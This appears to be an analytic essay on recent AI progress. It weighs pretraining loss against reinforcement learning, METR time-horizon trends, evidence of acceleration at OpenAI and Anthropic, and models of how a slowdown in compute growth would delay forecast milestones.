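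The timing mostly fits gw's explanation. gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, which leaves enough time for one or more larger runs. However, Mowshowitz sees the first improvement in GPT-5.3, which came out about a month before Spud, so Spud alone can't account for the whole change. gw claims only that METR should have considered this explanation before more dramatic ones, not that it is proven.

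Mowshowitz interprets the figures more broadly, as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. If AI systems were helping researchers find better pretraining methods, loss could fall faster even at a company with no backlog.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, offers a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That pattern would fit if much of OpenAI's sudden change came from catching up, but a smaller acceleration at Anthropic would still need another explanation. The two companies use different test code, so the slopes are not directly comparable.

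### Capability during the plateau

OpenAI's models kept improving after their pretraining loss stopped falling in 2023, so other factors must also matter. The table lists the losses beside Epoch AI's ECI scores.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.90 | 147.1 |
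| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | 153.3 |

The biggest jump came with o1, one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Kaplan used the same models to argue that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article in The Rupture Brief. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives 149 for o3. Anthropic added many of its own benchmarks to Epoch AI's method, so the two scales aren't strictly comparable, but their scores for these models differ by no more than about two points.

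OpenAI took the other route, more pretraining, with GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6, about 9 points above GPT-4o, while o1 gained 14 points over GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. Outsiders don't know how much compute each route took, so these scores don't show that RL required less. But 14 months after GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 with about the same loss, so changes other than lower loss added about 21 points.

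### When progress sped up

Progress sped up across the frontier in these years, not just at OpenAI. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI separately estimates that the frontier ECI score rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

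Growth in the time horizon may have sped up by more than 40 percent. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives an updated estimate of about 3.5 months since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. According to KIberblick, METR's figure was 3.6 months in November 2026, so the faster pace had continued.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested for the speedup by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicted the later scores. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several curves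 that bend upwards fitted almost as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration. Its estimated start, April 2024, came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Progress also sped up among models without long reasoning. Their best score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024, then reached 137.6 a year later. Epoch AI notes that around this time developers also used more RL after pretraining and gave models more compute for each answer.

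The nearly flat year after GPT-4 fits the definition of a local slowdown in capability, since growth stopped and then more than recovered, but it is weak evidence of one. GPT-4 was far ahead when it came out, and in 2023 no other company's model in Epoch AI's data came within five points of it, so the record stayed flat while competitors were improving quickly. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval about nine points wide.

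### How reinforcement learning replaces new text

In RL, the model writes most of the text it trains on. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times, and one attempt passes the tests. A simple RL method gives each attempt a weight equal to its score minus the average score. The successful attempt gets 1 − 1/8 = 7/8, and each failure gets −1/8. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to these weights. After many problems, the model more often uses steps that lead to a correct answer, such as checking its work or trying a different method.

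The method works only if the task is neither too easy nor too hard. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need harder tasks as models improve. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt produces an average of 10 million tokens per success.

RL also provides little information for the compute it uses. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. It carries about 0.54 bits on average if the model passes one time in eight, and about 0.01 bits if it passes one time in 1,000. Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model a correct answer for every token. RL can still add a lot of capability because its signal is about whether a whole solution works, while much of the pretraining signal is about details such as which synonym a writer chose.

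Longer reasoning uses more compute after training rather than during it. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering uses about 100 times as many operations as one that writes 100, and somewhat more once attention is included. The extra tokens let the model split a hard step into easier ones and detect mistakes. RL makes this worthwhile by training the model to use those tokens well.

This raises the possibility that recent progress came from companies spending more and more to run their models. The AI safety group Redwood Research argues in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* that this spending explains only a minority of the progress. One test is to compare how quickly the cost of completing METR's tasks doubles with how quickly the time horizon does. If the cost doubles faster, each hour of human work that a model can replace is getting more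 expensive, and limits on spending will eventually constrain the trend.

### How much progress continues at the same loss

Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress comes from something other than lower loss. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's pretrained base on text from after its training data ended. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He then fitted the formula

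ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52 percent of their progress would have continued at a fixed loss. The formula explained 90 percent of the variation in scores.

Ivanov's result changed little when he measured loss on web pages or other text instead of code, which suggests that the choice of text matters little when predicting ECI scores. This partly answers Ord's objection that OpenAI's test on code might exaggerate recent gains because newer models train on more code. However, Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models.

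OpenAI's record gives a higher share. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, released a year apart with little change in loss, the ECI rose by 10.6 points, about three-quarters of the 14 points a year at the frontier. The comparison starts after the jump to reasoning models, so it doesn't count that jump as yearly progress. But it rests on only two models, and a different pair would give a different figure.

Both estimates suggest that if pretraining stopped improving, progress would slow by between a quarter and a half. The true slowdown could be larger, because open-weight developers can train on answers from stronger models, which raises their scores without lowering the loss of their base models. If pretraining stalled everywhere, they would soon have fewer improvements to copy. Ivanov also warns that his estimate may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if developers could improve them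 only through later training and longer reasoning.

### Where the gains from RL level off

The overall index shows no sign that gains from RL are slowing. Epoch AI describes the index's growth since September 2024 as linear. The record score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a narrower benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at this kind of setting. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any change in the trend hard to detect.

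The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's trials of tasks that depend more on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that performance is lower on such tasks, but showing that it has stopped improving would require repeating the same tasks with successive models.

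RL may also have benefited from a one-time shift of training compute toward it. Suppose a developer uses 1 percent of its training compute for RL and then raises the share to 50 percent. RL compute grows 50-fold without any increase in the total, equal to about 2.8 years of growth at fourfold a year. After that, RL compute can't grow much faster than total compute. dprkay, another LessWrong user, thinks the share is already very high and perhaps impossible to double again (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Leading developers don't publish the share, so the timing of any slowdown from this cause is hard to predict.

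### Why capability didn't jump in 2026

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break when OpenAI's loss suddenly fell, though the fall should have produced a burst of capability. Three METR researchers proposed a reason in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. They think models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many tokens to solve a problem. OpenAI's models improved mainly in the second ability during the plateau and may have improved more in the first afterwards. Models can write at length on both indexes, so the scores reflect both abilities and could rise smoothly while the main source of improvement shifted from one to the other.

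If that is right, OpenAI's record is a good example of substitution, because RL kept capability rising while pretraining stalled, and pretraining then supplied a larger share of the gains. But METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports.

The index could also obscure a jump. dprkay suggests that ECI scores may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's recent work suggests a more abrupt change. KIberblick reports that soon after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in an internal discussion. Few benchmarks include unsolved problems, so an index built from benchmarks could easily not reflect this change.

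### One speedup at each company

The frontier trend combines several companies, which didn't all speed up at the same time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger looked at each company's best ECI scores separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI led the field after its speedup, so its trend was nearly the same as the frontier's for a while, but Anthropic later caught up.

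Epoch AI's scores roughly confirm the change at Anthropic. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its best models gained 12.5 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 21 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. However, Fable 5 belongs to a new model family above Opus. Among Opus models alone, up to Opus 5 in July 2026, the later pace was 18 points a year, 1.4 times the earlier one.

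People often attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help its researchers write code. nostalgebraist asks why the cause shouldn't be large-scale RL, which reached Anthropic a year or more after it reached OpenAI. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the earlier speedup, and the two speedups were similar in size. The frontier also isn't moving about four times as fast as before 2024, as it might be if agents had added a second boost on top of RL.

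That argument makes a single shared cause plausible but doesn't establish it. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, months before the company's trend changed. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore works only if Anthropic scaled up RL well after releasing its first such model. Two different causes could also happen to produce speedups of similar size, and the data for a single company are sparse and noisy.

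If nostalgebraist is right, some of the frontier's steady growth comes from companies adopting the same method at different times. Growth would slow once every leading company had adopted it, unless a new method arrived.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study of progress inside Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, the study found that AI might be roughly doubling the speed of progress there. dprkay quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This fits Kaplan's later report of low training compute for most of that year's Claude models.

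METR used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which the recent trend is about 29 points a year. dprkay redrew the published chart in several ways and found that the size of the speedup depends on how one treats Mythos, a new and more capable family of models. If Mythos brought both a one-time jump and faster growth afterwards, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster growth began ten weeks after Anthropic first had the model, the ratio is 1.69. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the earlier pace only recently.

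It isn't clear whether METR's statement also rules out a one-time increase in compute. A company can train one unusually large model without changing how fast its compute grows in the long run. dprkay finds Mythos's large improvement over Opus 4.7 hard to explain without such an increase, unless Anthropic used unusually little compute for Opus 4.7.

Even if compute growth didn't change, something other than AI assistance could have doubled the pace. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the study, two pointed to new staff: one ranked hiring first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. A third preferred an explanation that doesn't involve AI, which the public version conceals. The error bars are also very wide, and dprkay thinks the apparent acceleration could still be noise. The study is stronger evidence that Anthropic sped up than that its AI systems caused the change.

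### Whether OpenAI ran short of text

OpenAI's plateau is the closest thing in the record to a pretraining bottleneck at a leading company, but scarce text probably didn't cause it. Anthropic could draw on the same public web, and its models' loss kept falling. OpenAI also reached a much lower loss with GPT-4.5. The largest text datasets that developers disclosed in this period were much smaller than the roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated to exist.

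A shortage of particular kinds of text, such as good code or technical writing, could still have contributed even while ordinary web pages were plentiful. OpenAI doesn't publish the size or contents of its datasets, and gw doesn't explain why the company's attempts to scale up pretraining failed.

The company may also have chosen to keep using pretrained models of roughly the same quality and spend more on RL because RL produced larger gains for the same money. In that case, the flat loss wouldn't mean that pretraining had reached a limit. A developer who runs out of text doesn't have that choice, and RL might not make up the difference as easily, since it starts from what the model learned in pretraining. The plateau therefore shows that capability can rise quickly for almost three years with little improvement in loss, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if pretraining couldn't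 improve.

### Catching up or speeding up

The losses of OpenAI's future models should help show whether the company was catching up or has achieved a lasting acceleration. If it was mostly applying two years of delayed research, its loss should fall more slowly once that research is used up. If AI systems are speeding up pretraining research, the rapid fall could continue. At the 2026 rate, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months.

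The test could be misleading. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, according to The Rupture Brief, and a gap after the pause could be mistaken for the end of a backlog. Loss also gets harder to reduce as it nears the floor, so a slower fall wouldn't necessarily mean slower research. OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing the pretraining compute for each of the 13 models, which would let outsiders see how much of the 2026 improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

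## Models of AI progress if compute growth slows

Even a complete record of OpenAI's compute would cover only years in which compute was growing. To estimate the effect of a compute slowdown, researchers fit equations linking progress to compute over those years, then use them to calculate progress under slower compute growth. The resulting estimates of the size and length of the slowdown in progress are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The most direct attempt, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), forecasts delays of two to seven years for some milestones on METR's time-horizon scale.

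### From compute growth to time horizons

Their first equation makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A·C)

C is training compute and A is the multiplier for better methods. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute a developer spends on experiments, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps. A positive β means each further percentage gain gets harder as methods improve.

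Let g stand for a yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The first equation then gives

g_Y = ε(g_C + g_A)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experiments grow faster than that rate can match, the rate rises until A catches up. It settles where βg_A = λg_E, so

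g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes months, and they ignore the lag. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, the two results combine into

g_Y = ε(1 + λ/β)·g_compute

The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving one growth rate halves the other. They estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With compute growing fourfold a year, those values imply that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

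This is the last row of the earlier worked example, in which all efficiency growth depends on compute. The slowdown lasts exactly as long as compute grows slowly.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown comes from one company's spending plans, since Epoch AI thought that chips and power would probably allow fourfold growth until 2030.

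With the slowdown, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach it at 80 percent reliability seven years later than they would without the slowdown.

A simplified version shows where these numbers come from. Suppose compute growth drops abruptly in January 2028 from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, which is 30 percent of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the horizon then takes 23 months instead of seven. If the old trend would have reached one month in September 2029, it had 20 months left to run. Those 20 months become 20/0.3 ≈ 67, and the milestone moves to the summer of 2033. In general,

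delay = m(1/r − 1)

where m is the time left on the old trend when the slowdown starts and r is the share of the old growth rate that remains.

| Milestone | Time left on the old trend | Delay in this example | Published delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% reliability | 5.6 months | 1.1 years | 2 years |
| One month, 50% reliability | 20 months | 3.9 years | about 4 years |
| One month, 80% reliability | 36 months | 7 years | 7 years |

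The last row assumes that a model's 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins.

### What the steady years can't separate

The second equation has no term for human or AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, a loop in which AI systems improve AI research fast enough to speed up progress without more chips. If such a loop started, their forecast would no longer apply.

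They also tried including the number of human researchers, which had grown 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. If compute growth halved while hiring continued, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the weights come from another uncertain estimate, and the historical trend can't be used to check them because compute, staff and methods all grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so very different models fit the same straight line.

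| What drives better methods | Doubling time, compute growing 4x a year | Doubling time, compute growing 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments only | 7 months | 14 months |
| Experiments and human researchers | 7 months | about 13 months |
| Neither: methods improve 3.5x a year regardless | 7 months | about 9 months |

The 3.5-fold rate in the last row is the team's own estimate of past algorithmic progress, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The first and last rows show the same past progress but very different future progress.

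One experiment separates the effect of compute from the effect of time by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods barely change. The horizon rose with training compute, following similar trend lines in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after an adjustment for models that had too much or too little training text for their size. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The result supports the first equation but doesn't test the second, which is where the rows of the table differ.

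The lines also level off slightly at the top. If that bend is real, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, so a slowdown in compute growth causes a longer delay. Allowing for the bend raised the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth before 2026 came from this easier range, so a forecast that treats every doubling alike may be too optimistic about later ones.

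### The time horizons of 2026

So far the forecast has been too pessimistic. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the horizon had then doubled every seven months, it would have reached 40 hours around January 2028. Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, a little above the old trend (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks of that forecast, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

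In November METR published results from a set with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is more than a year ahead of the old trend, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

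Under the proportional rule, a doubling time that short would need compute to grow about 15-fold a year. No public estimate is close to that, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Developers don't publish how much compute they use for experiments and RL, so total research compute could have grown faster than training runs did. More probably, either each unit of compute now yields a longer horizon, perhaps because of RL, or something other than compute is contributing. If each unit does yield more, halving compute growth would still halve the rate of progress, but from a higher starting rate.

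The pace of progress affects which milestones a slowdown would delay. At the faster pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the one-month time horizon arrives in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay it.

The dates are less certain than the growth rates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by eight months at the old pace, or by 28 months after a slowdown like the one in the worked example.

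METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a September 2026 estimate of the frontier's 80 percent horizon, 26.7 hours, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimate was 133 times the horizon OpenAI saw on its own research tasks and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were around 10 minutes. As Naam discusses, some of the gap may come from tasks nobody could have finished. But if even part of the gap is real, a one-month horizon on ordinary research work is several doublings further off than on METR's tasks, and a compute slowdown in 2028 would still delay much of the progress toward it.

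### Replacing experiments with research labour

AI systems that can do research add labour, and how much that helps depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. The table shows how much research effort rises as labour grows, with compute held fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

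| Elasticity σ | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, the amount of compute limits how fast research can progress, however much labour is added. If it is above 1, researchers can keep making up for experiments they lack the compute to run by choosing better ones, running smaller ones or thinking longer about the results.

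Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily substitute compute for researchers, they should respond by buying far more compute per employee. These companies did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which would imply that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

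But the companies' models also grew, so a test near the size of the latest model took more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted these frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they found that each experiment had become more expensive relative to labour. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

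The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the companies' compute for experiments is a guess. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Later in 2025, Whitfill and other co-authors assumed that training took only a tenth of research compute, leaving nine times as much for experiments. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but the 27-fold gap between the two assumptions shows how little outsiders know about it.

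The elasticity also determines whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the ceiling prevents this unless ideas get easier to find as methods improve, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, research accelerates when λ/β exceeds 1. The OpenAI estimate of λ/β is 0.95, slightly below that threshold, but it is too uncertain to show whether the true ratio exceeds 1. If σ equals 1, λ/β multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1 for research to accelerate. With the weight of 0.67 from the same estimate, the product is 0.64.

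*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists running experiments, running AI researchers and training the next model as uses of compute that could each limit progress separately if compute ran short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deals only with how far AI labour can replace human labour, and states that it doesn't describe when a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop the acceleration.

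### What the 2026 speedup says about substitution

METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest bottleneck view, which holds that progress moves at the pace of the slower-growing input. Compute growth hadn't sped up, so on that view extra labour should have made little difference.

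Davidson still thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later, and has always considered this the most plausible version of the bottleneck view. The table shows why one doubling can't rule it out. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speedup, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converts into 1.7 times the historical pace. If we assume for simplicity that all progress comes from research, a 1.7-fold gain takes about 2.9 times as much labour at σ = 1 and 5.7 times as much at σ = 0.5. The larger increase is a lot but not absurd for a company running many AI agents. Another tenfold increase in labour would then triple research effort at σ = 1 but add only about 15 percent at σ = 0.5.

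The simplification affects the result, though. If half of progress came from larger training runs that AI labour can't speed up, research would have had to go 2.4 times as fast, which is above the ceiling for σ = 0.5 with equal weights. A lower weight on compute would raise the ceiling. The evidence therefore counts against severe complementarity but is much less informative about milder forms.

The scale-dependent gains discussed earlier are a separate risk, because extra labour can't replace larger training runs. METR found no approaching bottleneck, which Davidson counts as evidence against this risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also gives that finding prominence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,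 so outsiders can't judge how easily the finding could be explained away.

All of this also assumes that AI caused most of the speedup. If RL or new staff caused it instead, the episode is weaker evidence about whether AI labour can replace experiments. Davidson concludes that acceleration without extra compute "could go either way". Even without it, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

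### Compute in timeline forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave little time for a compute shortage to matter. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define it as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

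These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but that condition doesn't rule out a shortage of chips or money. Several of the forecasting methods extend recent trends in research skill, automation or self-reported productivity, so they implicitly assume that the compute growth behind those trends will continue. The group's fuller model includes compute directly. It forecasts how much effective compute a given level of automation needs, and since August it has simulated the training run required to put a software improvement to use. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report that adding this simulation makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

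In their simplest August model, a late slowdown would delay a near milestone only a little. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would mean AI could replace human coders. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If a compute shortage lengthened the doubling time to ten months from January 2028, the date would slip to October.

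The delay would be much longer for slower forecasts. In August, Lifland's median date for automated coding was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070. A forecaster with these dates needs an explicit view on compute after 2028, because most of the remaining progress would happen then. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. Each move made his forecast less sensitive to a shortage late in the decade.

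Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that from January 2027 companies use at most 15 percent of their compute to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts at 64 percent, so the limit would cut its research compute 4.3-fold, undoing about a year of growth at a fourfold annual rate. If total compute kept growing at the old rate afterwards, the cut itself would delay progress by only about a year. Under the proportional rule, a shortage that lowered the growth rate would instead cause a delay that increased every year the shortage lasted.
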